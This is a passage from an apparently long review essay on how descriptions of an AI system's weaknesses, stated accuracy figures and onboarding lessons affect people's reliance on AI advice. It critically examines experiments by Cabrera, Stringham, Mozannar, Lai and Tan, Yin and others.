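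The researchers argue that the discrepancy should not affect the comparison between conditions, because it was the same for everyone who had an AI. That holds only if the descriptions did not change how people reacted to it. Participants who had the AI without descriptions could discover that the supposedly 90% accurate system made many mistakes, but they did not know where to expect them. Those who had descriptions could attribute most of the mistakes to the subgroups named on screen and stay confident in the AI on other cases. The extra reliance on ordinary cases, if it was real, might therefore be smaller for an AI whose stated accuracy was correct.

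Participants had little incentive to answer well, since they earned $2 regardless of accuracy. The researchers considered a bonus for accuracy but judged it unnecessary, partly because their participants without an AI scored 56% on reviews, compared with 51% for participants who could earn a bonus in an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan. Random clicking would score 50% on this task, so neither figure shows that people were trying. The 90% accuracy on satellite images is better evidence of effort.

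Participants saw each case and the AI's answer together, without first giving their own answer, so the study could not record whether they switched. Reliance therefore has to be inferred from accuracy. This is fairly safe for ordinary reviews, where the AI was right on 19 of 20 and participants could disagree only by choosing the other label. It is less safe for weak cases in the image tasks, where someone who rejected the AI's answer could still choose another wrong one.

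The experiment tested crowdworkers, not experts, on tasks with low stakes. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that a radiologist might notice an AI's failures sooner than a crowdworker and so learn less from a description. They add that people may act more cautiously when mistakes have serious consequences. Either difference could change the results, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

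Some of the paper's summaries claim more than its tests support. According to the abstract, descriptions help people identify AI failures and increase their reliance on the AI when it is more accurate. When the AI with descriptions was compared with the AI alone, the evidence that descriptions help people identify failures came from one of six subgroups, and the difference in reliance was not significant in any task. The caption to the chart of subgroup results nevertheless states that participants relied more on the AI with descriptions in every task. The 14-point gain on reviews includes the benefit of having the AI at all, so it does not measure what adding a description to an existing AI product would achieve.

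### Replications and extensions

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication or a version of the experiment with professionals. Two later studies, one with a language model and one with a medical classifier, address parts of the question, but neither measures whether people override the AI.

The language-model study comes from Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They group the work of Cabrera and colleagues with "onboarding", meaning training before people start to use an AI, although the descriptions in the 2023 experiment appeared during the task. Their own study did use training, and they also examined whether real language models have weaknesses that are worth describing. They propose two measures for a subgroup:

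coverage = AI errors in the subgroup / all AI errors

error ratio = AI errors in the subgroup / correct AI answers in the subgroup

By these measures, the 2023 experiment had very favorable conditions. The mock AI made eight errors in 30 cases, and seven of them fell in the subgroups with descriptions, for a combined coverage of 87.5%. The error ratios were 3/2 = 1.5 and 4/1 = 4. Stringham and colleagues used a much lower threshold of 0.5, or one error in every three answers, to look for weaknesses in school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they require. For GPT-4o, only one skill met the threshold. It accounted for 11.2% of the model's errors, so even a perfect description of it would not have warned users about the other 88.8%. For the older GPT-3.5-turbo, five skills together covered 37.6% of errors. Other ways of sorting the problems might reveal more concentrated weaknesses,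 and newer models may have different ones.

Errors can also be so widespread that naming subgroups adds little. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded the threshold in every mathematics subject, so a warning about mathematics in general would have covered the same errors.

A developer also has to find the weaknesses before describing them, whereas the 2023 researchers built them into the mock AI. Stringham and colleagues tested four automatic methods on known weaknesses and had another language model rate how well each description matched the weakness, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The simplest method, giving GPT-4o all of a model's errors and asking what they have in common, scored between about 2.2 and 4.5 depending on the model and the questions. A more elaborate method based on clusters of similar questions never scored above 3.25. Descriptions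 scoring 3 often omitted key aspects of the weakness and could mislead users.

Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each of 20 MMLU questions. The participants then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and decided again for the same questions. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (Cohen's d = 0.88, p = 0.0009). People without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those with it.

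The study had no control group, so participants might have done better on the second attempt even without the descriptions. They were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because a pilot with six crowdworkers had produced only two responses that the researchers trusted. The pilot adds to the doubts about whether participants in the 2023 experiment were motivated.

The results by subject show why it matters whether a description appears beside the case it applies to. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. The descriptions named almost all the subjects where accuracy rose. Where it fell, participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions did not clearly fit. Cabrera and colleagues avoided such mistakes by attaching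 each description to the right case, but a developer can do this only if software can identify the subgroup. That is easy for reviews under 50 words but difficult for questions that users ask in their own words in a chat.

Stringham and colleagues measured whether people could anticipate an AI's failures instead of how accurately they answered, because people can know that an AI will fail and still be unable to answer the question themselves. The distinction would have been useful in the 2023 review task, where accuracy alone cannot show whether participants understood the descriptions but still couldn't identify a fake review, or ignored the descriptions.

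The medical study, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), used a real classifier that estimates from a photograph whether a skin lesion is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The participants, 418 lay users from the UK, judged 15 of its predictions. Beforehand, some saw no example predictions, while others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or one of each. Another group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

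Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the researchers compared these ratings with the classifier's actual performance. On about half of these comparisons, the group told about the limitation differed significantly from the group that saw no examples, though not in a consistent direction. The fairest test of the limitation statement is a comparison with the group that saw the same kinds of examples without it, and Ventura and colleagues found no significant difference between those two groups. As in the 2023 experiment, the text appeared to have an effect mainly when the comparison group also lacked other information.

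Participants also had little to act on, because they learned from the statement that the classifier was fragile but not which of the 15 predictions were affected. The statement therefore worked more like a global limitation statement than a behavior description.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that which cases people saw mattered more than what they had read. Each participant received one of five sets of cases. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how closely trust ratings matched the classifier's performance, and the introductory information added only about 3%. Part of that gap comes from the method, because the sets differed in how often the classifier was right. A participant who gave every prediction the same rating would therefore match the classifier's performance better in some sets than in others. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation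 and the introductory information added 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally.

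## Does it help to describe the failures before the work begins?

A manual, a model card or a training session reaches users before they start work, whereas the descriptions in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment appeared beside each case. The museum volunteer who reads about dim images in the morning must remember the description in the afternoon, recognize that an image is dim, and decide to override the app.

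Suppose that each of these steps succeeds 80% of the time and that the volunteer never mistakes an ordinary image for a dim one. Perfect use of the description added six correct answers, so reading it in advance adds 6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 3.1. With a note beside every dim image, the volunteer doesn't have to remember or recognize anything and only has to make the decision, so the gain rises to 6 × 0.8, or 4.8, although neither format makes the volunteer better at naming birds.

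A volunteer who forgets the details and remembers only that the app has trouble with some images is in the same position as one who has read a general warning. They may do worse than if they had followed the app every time.

Advance reading has one practical advantage, which is that it doesn't require software that can tell when a case belongs to the subgroup.

### Guidelines for spotting fake reviews

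Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested how well people apply written rules a few minutes after reading them. They used hotel reviews, half genuine and half written by crowdworkers who had never stayed at the hotel. The rules came from published research and described the reviews, not the weaknesses of an AI. For instance, fake reviews use more superlatives and say more about things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, while genuine ones give more concrete detail about the room.

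The first experiment had 480 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, 80 in each of six groups. One group read the guidelines, which stayed on screen for at least 30 seconds. Three groups worked through ten example reviews, guessing each label before seeing the right answer, the AI's answer and the words that had influenced the AI. A fifth group had both guidelines and examples, and the sixth had no training. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without AI help, earning five cents for each correct answer.

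People who read only the guidelines did significantly better than people who had no training (p = 0.0175). The guidelines group saw no examples and received no feedback, so its improvement can be credited to the text. But the improvement was small. Accuracy after training was around 60%, or 12 out of 20 reviews, whichever tutorial people took, and the differences among all six groups explained only 3.3% of the variation in accuracy. The AI used to build the tutorials, a simple word-counting classifier, was right 86.3% of the time.

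Adding examples to the guidelines brought no detectable benefit. The group given both did not differ significantly from the untrained group (p = 0.10), even though 90% of its members called the tutorial useful, the highest share of any group. Users' opinions of a text are therefore a poor guide to whether it helped them.

Interviews with 16 engineering graduate students suggest why the gains were so small. All eight who had seen guidelines remembered a couple of the rules and used them. But the four who had received only guidelines all said there were too many to memorize, and participants wanted to keep the list in view while they worked. One said the tutorial was helpful but "just hard not being able to reference it". These students had read the rules in the same session as the work, so an employee who read a similar list last month would presumably remember less.

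A one-sentence behavior description is easier to remember than such a list, and the cases it covers may be easier to recognize. Anyone can see that a review is short, but people need to know how many emotional words are usual before they can judge whether a review has unusually many. The experiment may therefore underestimate how well people would remember and apply a good description. It also did not measure whether they would override an AI, because participants saw no AI advice during the test.

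In a second experiment, another 480 people all took the tutorial with guidelines and examples, then judged reviews with different amounts of help. Coloring the ten most important words by whether they pointed to a fake or a genuine review raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Highlighting the same words in a single color, which showed that they mattered but not which kind of review they pointed to, made no significant difference (p = 0.67).

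Like a note beside the case, the two-color highlights reduced the need to remember and recognize the patterns. They also revealed roughly what the AI would answer, since a reader could see which color dominated, so some of the gain may have come from following the AI rather than applying the lesson. Lai and colleagues observe that the improvement was similar to one in an earlier experiment where participants had hardly any training. The two experiments recruited people separately, so the comparison is informal, but it suggests that the tutorial contributed little to accuracy once people had live help.

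Some participants could also reopen the guidelines while they worked, as the students had wanted. They did not do significantly better than people who had only the two-color highlights. This comparison is a weak test of whether a reminder helps, because those participants could already see the highlights and the AI's answer. Neither experiment included a group that could consult the guidelines with no other assistance, which would have been a fairer test.

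### Finding rules that people need

Everyone in that experiment got the same guidelines, regardless of what they already knew. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, instead look for cases where people currently make the wrong choice about whether to rely on an AI. They use a method called IntegrAI to produce rules such as "ignore the AI on highways at night", and teach people these rules before work begins.

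It starts with two kinds of data from people who have had no lesson: their answers without the AI, and whether they use its answer when they have it. A separate model then converts every case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together. A region is a neighborhood in this space, with a center and a radius, and every region has a label that recommends either using the AI's answer or ignoring it. The algorithm searches for the region with the largest gain:

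gain = errors people make there now − errors they would make by following the label

In the museum example, a volunteer who always follows the app makes 12 errors on the 20 dim images. Ignoring the app would reduce these to 6, so the label "ignore" has a gain of 6. If the volunteer already ignored the app on dim images, the gain from selecting that region would be 0, even though the app is just as bad at it. A list of the AI's weaknesses, by contrast, may include ones that everyone has already noticed, which lengthen the lesson without changing what people do. The algorithm can also select regions where people ignore the AI but should follow it.

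The algorithm adds regions one at a time. Each region must be neither too small nor too large, and the same label must be the better choice for a minimum share of its cases. The method assumes that people will continue as before on cases outside every region.

A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then drafts a description of each region from short captions of 15 cases inside it and 5 outside. The program finds the outside case that fits the draft best and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the material and prompts the model for a new draft. For one region of empty highways at night, the first draft mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the absence of cars, because captions list only what a picture contains. After the program added busy city streets as a contrast, the description became "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night in various weather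 conditions".

The repeated drafting seems to matter less than this example suggests. In a test where the correct description was an object's name, such as "apple", the similarity between the model's description and that name was 67.0 without redrafting and 68.0 after ten rounds. The 1-point difference is well within the stated uncertainty of about 3 points.

Each region becomes a short lesson. The learner sees the AI's answer to one case from the region, judges the case, and finds out whether they and the AI were right. The program then shows the region's description and recommendation, the accuracy of people and of the AI in that region, and a gallery of further cases. At the end, learners repeat the lessons whose example they got wrong. Unlike the participants in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, they learn how people's accuracy compares with the AI's in each region, although the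 figure for people is an average and not their own.

### Traffic lights: the lesson and the advice

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on crowdworkers who judged whether a blurred photograph taken from a car contained a traffic light. A real object-detection model provided an answer, a confidence score and a box around the supposed light. The researchers used data from 25 people to find ten regions, then recruited 50 new participants for each of four arms. Each participant judged 20 photographs per condition.

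Some participants saw advice during the task. Whenever a photograph fell into one of the regions, the screen showed the region's description and a recommendation to rely on the AI or ignore it. People who had taken the full lesson worked both with and without this advice, in random order, so the effects of the lesson and the advice can be examined separately.

| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per photograph |
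|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 5.4 |
| AI alone | 79.0% | – |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 7.8 |
| Person with AI, after the lesson | 82.6% | 5.9 |
| Person with AI, with advice during the task | 81.4% | 8.7 |
| Person with AI, after the lesson and with advice | 79.9% | 7.6 |
| Person with AI, after examples and feedback only | 80.4% | 6.8 |

The lesson raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with a group that used the AI without a lesson, or about one more correct photograph in 20. This was the only improvement over that group that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). People also worked faster after the lesson.

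Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the lesson is sufficient and that showing the recommendations is not effective. Their data support the first conclusion better than the second. Recommendations without a lesson raised accuracy by 4.2 points, only 1.2 less than the lesson did. Given the published standard errors, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 points in favor of the recommendations to 6 in favor of the lesson. It is clearer that adding the recommendations to the lesson didn't help, since people who had both scored 2.7 points lower than people who had only the lesson. They also pressed the button that adopts the AI's answer on 66.5% of photographs, compared with 25.5% after the lesson alone, so the recommendations made them use the AI's answer more often without making them more accurate.

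The written descriptions account for at most 2.2 of the 5.4 points. The best available comparison is the group in the last row of the table, whose lessons consisted of an example and feedback, with no description, recommendation or gallery. Its accuracy was 3.2 points higher than that of people without a lesson. The full lesson added another 2.2 points, but this estimate is too imprecise to exclude zero. The last group's examples also came from regions that a different algorithm had found, so some of the 2.2 points may reflect better regions rather than the descriptions.

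Every participant, including those without a lesson, first read a card modeled on a model card. It explained what the AI was trained on, how accurate people and the AI were overall, and on which subgroups the AI's accuracy was unusual. The study therefore measures what a lesson adds for people who have already read a description of the AI's behavior. It can't show the effect of the card itself, because every group read it. People who had read the card and worked with the AI were still no more accurate than people working alone, which is not encouraging for a card by itself.

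### Exam questions: no improvement

The same method failed on a second task, answering MMLU questions. Participants saw GPT-3.5-turbo's answer with a one-sentence explanation, and those who took the lessons studied seven regions.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 72.9% |
| Person with AI | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after the lesson | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after the lesson and with advice | 73.7% |
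| Person with AI, with advice during the task | 69.8% |

Neither the lesson nor the advice helped. Advice without a lesson added about six seconds per question and may have done harm, although the drop of 5.2 points was not significant after correction (p = 0.101).

Mozannar and colleagues blame the wide accuracy gap between people and the AI, and the persuasiveness of the AI's explanations. A wider gap makes it more harmful to override the AI in poorly chosen cases. On the traffic lights, people and the AI were about equally accurate, so such overrides did little harm on average. On the exam questions, overriding a random fifth of the answers would lower accuracy by 0.2 × (72.9 − 52.8), or about 4 points. Advice to ignore the AI on these questions helps only in regions where the AI does worse than a person who is right about half the time.

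Some of the descriptions were also too vague to use. One described the AI as often wrong on "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics". A reader who remembered this would still not know which answers to doubt. The algorithm can find a group of cases that lie close together in the embedding even when no simple phrase distinguishes them from other cases. Stringham and colleagues found a similar problem two years later with descriptions of the same language model.

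Using or ignoring the AI may have been too narrow a choice for this task as well. Mozannar and colleagues mention a third option, combining the AI's advice with one's own reasoning, but leave it for later work. Someone who can't answer a statistics question gains nothing by ignoring the AI, but might benefit from a recommendation to look up the answer.

### Lessons about AI in general

A developer who hasn't found specific weaknesses to describe in a system could still teach users how such systems fail in general. Chiang and Yin (2022) take up this approach in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople’s Reliance*. Such instruction can explain, for example, that a model tends to do worse on data unlike its training data.

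The principle applies to many systems and won't go out of date when a developer updates one of them. But it is harder to use than a behavior description because users have to work out the subgroup themselves. A gardener who knows that LeafCheck may fail on unfamiliar plants can act on this only if they also know which plants were in its training data. "LeafCheck learned from six varieties of adult tomato plants" would supply that fact. Without it, the gardener may consider a plant unfamiliar because it looks odd to them, even though it may be common in the data. Ventura and colleagues tested a statement about altered skin photographs that left a similar gap.

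### How long a lesson lasts

The experiments by Lai and colleagues and by Mozannar and colleagues tested people right after the lesson, on about 20 cases at a time. Such a test can show that people understood a rule and could apply it while it was fresh. A radiologist or a loan officer would need to remember the rule for months, perhaps seeing only one case a week from the subgroup where the AI performs poorly.

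Immediate testing may also hide differences between ways of teaching. Lai and colleagues designed one of their tutorials around spaced repetition, in which learners see the same material again after a gap. Their algorithm chose examples so that important words reappeared at least three examples later. This tutorial did no better than one with randomly chosen examples, but the main purpose of spaced repetition is long-term retention, which a test in the same session can't measure. The second pass through missed lessons in Mozannar and colleagues' study could likewise have had a delayed benefit.

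A delayed test would need at least three groups: one that read the description once, one that read it again just before the test, and one that never read it. If only the group that reread the description did better than the group that never read it, people would have forgotten a useful description, and a reminder would be enough to restore its effect. If the group that reread it did no better either, the problem would be recognizing the cases described or knowing what to answer instead.

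## What does an accuracy figure do to reliance?

An accuracy figure is easier to remember than a list of weaknesses because it is a single number. But that number is the same for every case, so it can't help users decide which answers to override. At most, it can help them decide whether to rely on the AI or on their own judgment by default, and only if they know their own accuracy and the figure holds for their cases.

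### What a single percentage hides

Developers usually measure accuracy on held-out data, meaning cases they set aside while building the model. The result may be a poor guide to the model's accuracy on a particular user's cases. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) built four models that predict whether someone at a speed-dating event will want to see their date again. The models' accuracies were 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on data from 500 daters, but on the 40 dates in the experiment, all four gave the same answers and were right 80% of the time. The researchers arranged this deliberately, but a user's cases can also differ from the developer's without anyone planning it.

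An accuracy percentage also combines different kinds of error. For *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) built two versions of an email assistant that highlights requests for meetings. One highlighted too much and the other missed many requests, but both were right on 10 of 20 emails.

| | Eager version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests highlighted | 5 | 5 |
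| Other emails left alone | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Missed requests | 2 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Share of requests found | 71% | 38% |
| Share of highlights that were right | 38% | 71% |

Someone who knows only that the assistant is 50% accurate can't tell which kind of error to guard against. With the cautious version, 8 of the 13 emails without a highlight contained a request, so users had to read everything. With the eager version, only 2 of the 7 emails without a highlight contained one, and users mainly had to ignore false alarms.

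The researchers analyzed data from 325 crowdworkers who each handled 20 emails with one of the versions. People estimated the eager version's accuracy at about 71% and the cautious version's at about 58%. They also rated the eager version as more acceptable (5.65 compared with 5.12 on a seven-point scale). Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because designers commonly assume that visible mistakes annoy users more than hidden ones. They suspect that the effort of recovering from a mistake matters more, since users can ignore a wrong highlight in a moment but have to read carefully and schedule manually when a request is missed. Another possible reason is that the eager version's emails included 7 requests and the cautious version's included 13 (see the table), so people with the cautious version may have had more work to do.

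### Do people follow more, or choose better?

In their first experiment, Yin and colleagues recruited 1,994 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants predicted the outcome of each date, saw the model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some received no accuracy figure. Others read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large data set, and saw this figure again beside every prediction.

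During the first 20 dates, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. People within each of these two groups differed little, so a figure of 60% or 70% had about the same effect as no figure. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in the switch rate. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

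Every group saw identical predictions, so the higher figures must have caused the extra switching. But Yin and colleagues measured reliance only by the agreement fraction and the switch rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether people followed the predictions in the right cases.

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) provides some evidence on how an accuracy figure affects reliance. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was a simple word-based classifier.

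| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The accuracy statement closed about half the performance gap between people who saw only the prediction and the AI. However, greater compliance alone could explain this. With an AI that is right 87% of the time, people would achieve the whole gain by blindly following about 83% of its predictions instead of about 66%.

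Lai and Tan found that people who read the 87% accuracy figure followed the AI's correct predictions significantly more often than its incorrect ones (p < 0.001). For people who saw only the prediction, the difference was not significant. This is weak evidence that the figure improved people's judgment, because the difference was also significant (p = 0.015) among people who saw randomly highlighted words, which were very unlikely to have helped them spot the AI's mistakes.

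The researchers then replaced the true figure with false ones of 70%, 60% and 50%, and people followed the AI only slightly less. Even people who read that the AI was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss in this task, scored significantly higher than people who saw no figure. They did so by following an AI that was in fact right 87% of the time. Random highlighting also made people follow the AI more, so part of the effect may come from having any extra detail beside a prediction.

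A third experiment found no significant effect. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), 281 people decided whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then after seeing a system's advice. Some also read that the system was 75% accurate. This figure made no significant difference to how often people followed good advice, how often they rejected bad advice, or the agreement and switch fractions. People with and without the figure were also similarly accurate, at 55% and 54%. The sample was large enough to detect a moderate effect, but it could have missed a small one.

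The system was right on 7 of the 10 applications, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%. Participants in all conditions together scored 52%. He and colleagues attribute the shortfall to under-reliance, but about half of the participants' mistakes came from accepting bad advice, although only 3 in 10 recommendations were bad. By these counts, final answers matched about 79% of the bad recommendations and only 65% of the good ones. Some of these matches are coincidences, because people working alone in a pilot were right just 43% of the time and so would often have made the same mistake as the system without seeing its advice.

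The loan result fits the speed-dating experiment, where figures of 60% and 70% also made no difference. It fits less well with the hotel-review experiment, where even a figure of 50% led people to follow the predictions more often. This may be because participants in the loan and speed-dating studies committed to an answer before seeing the prediction, whereas people judging reviews saw it from the start and were close to guessing on their own. No one has tested this explanation by varying the order within a single study.

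### When experience contradicts the figure

After the first 20 dates, Yin and colleagues showed participants a screen with their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%. Participants then judged another 20 dates. The stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in the switch rate before the screen and 1.4% after it, a small but still significant effect. Two further experiments varied the model accuracy shown on the screen.

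| Experiment | Participants | Stated accuracies compared | Observed accuracy | Did the stated figure still matter afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 80% | Yes, but less |
| 2 | 757 in total | 60%, 90% | 100% | Yes |
| 2 | 757 in total | 60%, 90% | 55% | No significant effect |
| 3 | 1,042 | 50%, 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes |

In the third experiment, observed accuracy also affected later switching whether the stated figure was 50% or 90% (p < 0.001 for both). The second and third experiments seem to conflict at an observed accuracy of 55%, where the stated figure had an effect in the third but not in the second. Yin and colleagues suspect that the second experiment was too small to detect the effect of a 30-point gap between stated figures, while the third compared figures 40 points apart.

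People who saw a model fall short of its stated accuracy did not necessarily follow it less. In the first experiment, agreement with the model rose in every group after the feedback, even among people who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. An exploratory analysis suggests that the model's accuracy relative to their own mattered more than whether it matched the stated figure. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had been at least as accurate as the model, so nearly everyone learned that it was better than they were. However, when the stated accuracy was 90% and the observed accuracy was 55%, even people who had scored below 55% did not significantly increase their reliance.

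Participants received no feedback on individual dates, so they had no direct way to learn how often the model was right until the screen appeared. The experiment therefore measured how people weigh a developer's test result against a second figure for cases they have just seen. It doesn't show that users need 20 cases to discover an AI's real accuracy. In ordinary use, people often see no such screen. For example, gardeners who never find out whether their leaves were diseased have no observed accuracy to compare with the stated one.

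Users who keep track of a model's accuracy can easily be misled by 20 cases. If a model is right 80% of the time, about one user in five will see it get 14 or fewer of the first 20 right, and may underestimate its accuracy. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend that designers explain how uncertain such small samples are. A large gap between the stated and observed accuracy is unlikely to be chance, though. If a model were right 90% of the time on a user's cases, it would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting 11 or fewer of 20 right. A user who sees that result should discount the stated 90%, because it almost certainly doesn't apply to their cases.

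Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether an accuracy figure can prepare people for a disappointing system. All 116 participants first tried the email assistant on four messages. Those who then saw a gauge showing 50% expected the assistant to be right about 68% of the time, compared with 79% for those who did not see the gauge. The figure thus moved expectations less than halfway from 79% to the true 50%. The gauge's wording may also have confused some people, because it described 50% as the percentage of correct detections, which a user could take to mean that half of the highlights were right. The true share was 38% in the version that highlighted more readily and 71% in the version that highlighted less readily.

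In the experiment with 20 emails, acceptance ratings for the cautious version fell by an average of 0.81 points among people who had no preparation and 0.29 points among those who had seen the gauge. These groups had only 23 and 16 people, and the difference between them was not significant at the usual 5% level. When the gauge was pooled with two other forms of preparation, example sentences and a slider for adjusting the assistant's sensitivity, the drop for the cautious version was significantly smaller among prepared users. But across both versions, preparation had no detectable effect on how accurately or quickly people handled the emails.

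### Percentages, frequencies and analogies

Some readers may ignore a percentage because they don't understand it. Lai and Tan tested this by adding a frequency to the false 50% and 60% statements, such as "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times". At 50%, people who read the longer statement followed the AI about 10% less than people who read only the percentage, and their accuracy was about 7% lower. They no longer differed significantly from people who had seen no figure. Following the AI less was a more sensible response to the statement, and it reduced accuracy only because the statement was false.

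The longer sentence also repeated the figure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of format. Lai and Tan tried the longer sentence only with low figures, so it is unclear whether "87 out of 100" would make people follow an accurate AI more than "87%" does.

He and colleagues tried analogies instead, because they wondered whether people in the speed-dating experiment had misunderstood the percentage. Those who read a figure of 90% or 95% had agreed with the model in only about 80% of their final decisions. In the loan experiment, 102 participants each read that 75% accuracy was about as reliable as one of three things: the five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

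The analogies did not improve reliance on any measure, and participants who read them were less accurate (48%) than those who read only the percentage (55%). He and colleagues suggest that the analogies reminded people that the system could fail, so using their own judgment felt safer. Skill with numbers made no significant difference to how people responded. Familiarity with an analogy's subject made people rate the analogy as more useful but did not change their reliance. Some participants transferred their opinion of the subject to the system. One said they usually distrusted the weather forecast and "thought the same of the system".

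A follow-up with 248 people, each of whom saw analogies from several subject areas, also found no improvement. He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) later used analogies to explain an AI's advice rather than its accuracy figures, and again found no measurable benefit.

If comprehension is not the main obstacle, people may not know their own accuracy well enough to compare it with the AI's. He and colleagues think that participants overestimated their skill at judging loans, which is plausible given that people working alone scored 43% on the task. But overconfidence is not universal. When Lai and Tan asked participants to estimate how many reviews they had judged correctly, about 40% guessed too low and only 18% too high.

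A developer could address either error by publishing human accuracy beside the AI's. None of these four studies compared people who saw both figures with people who saw only the AI's. The speed-dating experiments included both figures in their feedback, but gave it to every participant. Yin and colleagues propose that people first try a task themselves, so they can compare their own score with the model's.

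### Benchmark scores and generative AI

Accuracy figures for language models usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A high average may be a poor guide to how a model will handle a particular request, because models can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones people find hard. For example, users could not have learned from GPT-3.5-turbo's overall MMLU score that it was weak in mathematics.

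With a generative tool, results also depend on how the user phrases the request. A classifier like LeafCheck gives the same answer to everyone who uploads a given photograph, but two people who want the same diagram may prompt a generative tool differently and get different diagrams. The developer's test can't account for the user's skill at writing prompts.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to a generative AI tool's error rate. Their 577 US participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors, and then saw a summary of the results. They could then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the prompts themselves and earning 50 cents for each success. The auction rules made it best for participants to bid what a chance was worth to them.

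Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If people had expected the same success rate to continue, a chance to use the tool would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a difference of 20 cents. Their bids differed by only about 6 cents. They may have doubted their own ability to write a good prompt rather than ignored the evidence. Still, the result suggests that even a true success rate, which people had just watched the tool achieve, affects use much less than the change in expected value would predict.

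Anthis and colleagues also varied whether the errors occurred on the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more, but average bids were 23 cents after those failures and 25 cents after failures on complex diagrams, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They point out that the two patterns were about equally easy to notice, and propose testing error patterns that are harder to learn.

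## Can admitting a weakness raise trust?

Publishing an AI's weakness may sometimes lead users to rely on it more, as Cabrera and colleagues suspected of the hotel reviews that had no description beside them. This could happen in two ways. A limitation statement could make errors look confined to certain cases, so the AI seems safer on all the others (the predictability account). It could also make the people behind the AI look honest, so users believe more of what they claim about it (the candor account).

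### Predictability and candor

Suppose an experienced museum volunteer is right on 90% of ordinary bird images and knows only that the app is right on 84% of all images. The volunteer then has good reason to prefer their own judgment. The museum adds that the app names the wrong bird on 60% of dim images, which make up 20% of all images. The volunteer can now work out that in every 100 images, the app gets 76 of the 80 ordinary ones right, or 95%, and should follow it on those. Admitting the weakness has justifiably increased the volunteer's reliance on the app for ordinary images.

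The volunteer needs the overall figure to reach that conclusion. Someone who reads only the sentence about dim images may assume that the app has no other weaknesses, which is often false. For example, most of the mathematics errors that Stringham and colleagues found in GPT-4o were outside its one especially weak skill.

Developers usually gain by hiding faults, so a reader may take an admitted weakness as a sign of honesty and become more willing to believe the advertised accuracy. The reader could then trust the app more on dim images as well as ordinary ones. This extra trust is warranted only if the developer's other claims are true, and a developer can be honest and still make an app that performs poorly.

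Both accounts predict that people will rely more on the AI for ordinary images after a developer describes its problem with dim ones, so testing that description alone can't distinguish between the two accounts. Researchers would also have to vary who reports the weakness and whether it relates to the AI's answers.

| What volunteers read | Predictability account | Candor account |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports the problem with dim images | More reliance on ordinary images | More reliance on ordinary images |
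| An independent tester reports the same problem | More reliance on ordinary images | No increase |
| The developer admits that the app drains the battery | No change | More reliance on all images |

If volunteers follow the app's bird names more often after reading about its battery problem, the developer's candor must be responsible, because the volunteers have learned nothing about the app's errors. If the tester's report affects reliance as much as the developer's, candor adds little. No published experiment appears to have made these comparisons, and both explanations could be partly right.

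### Knowing why an aid might err

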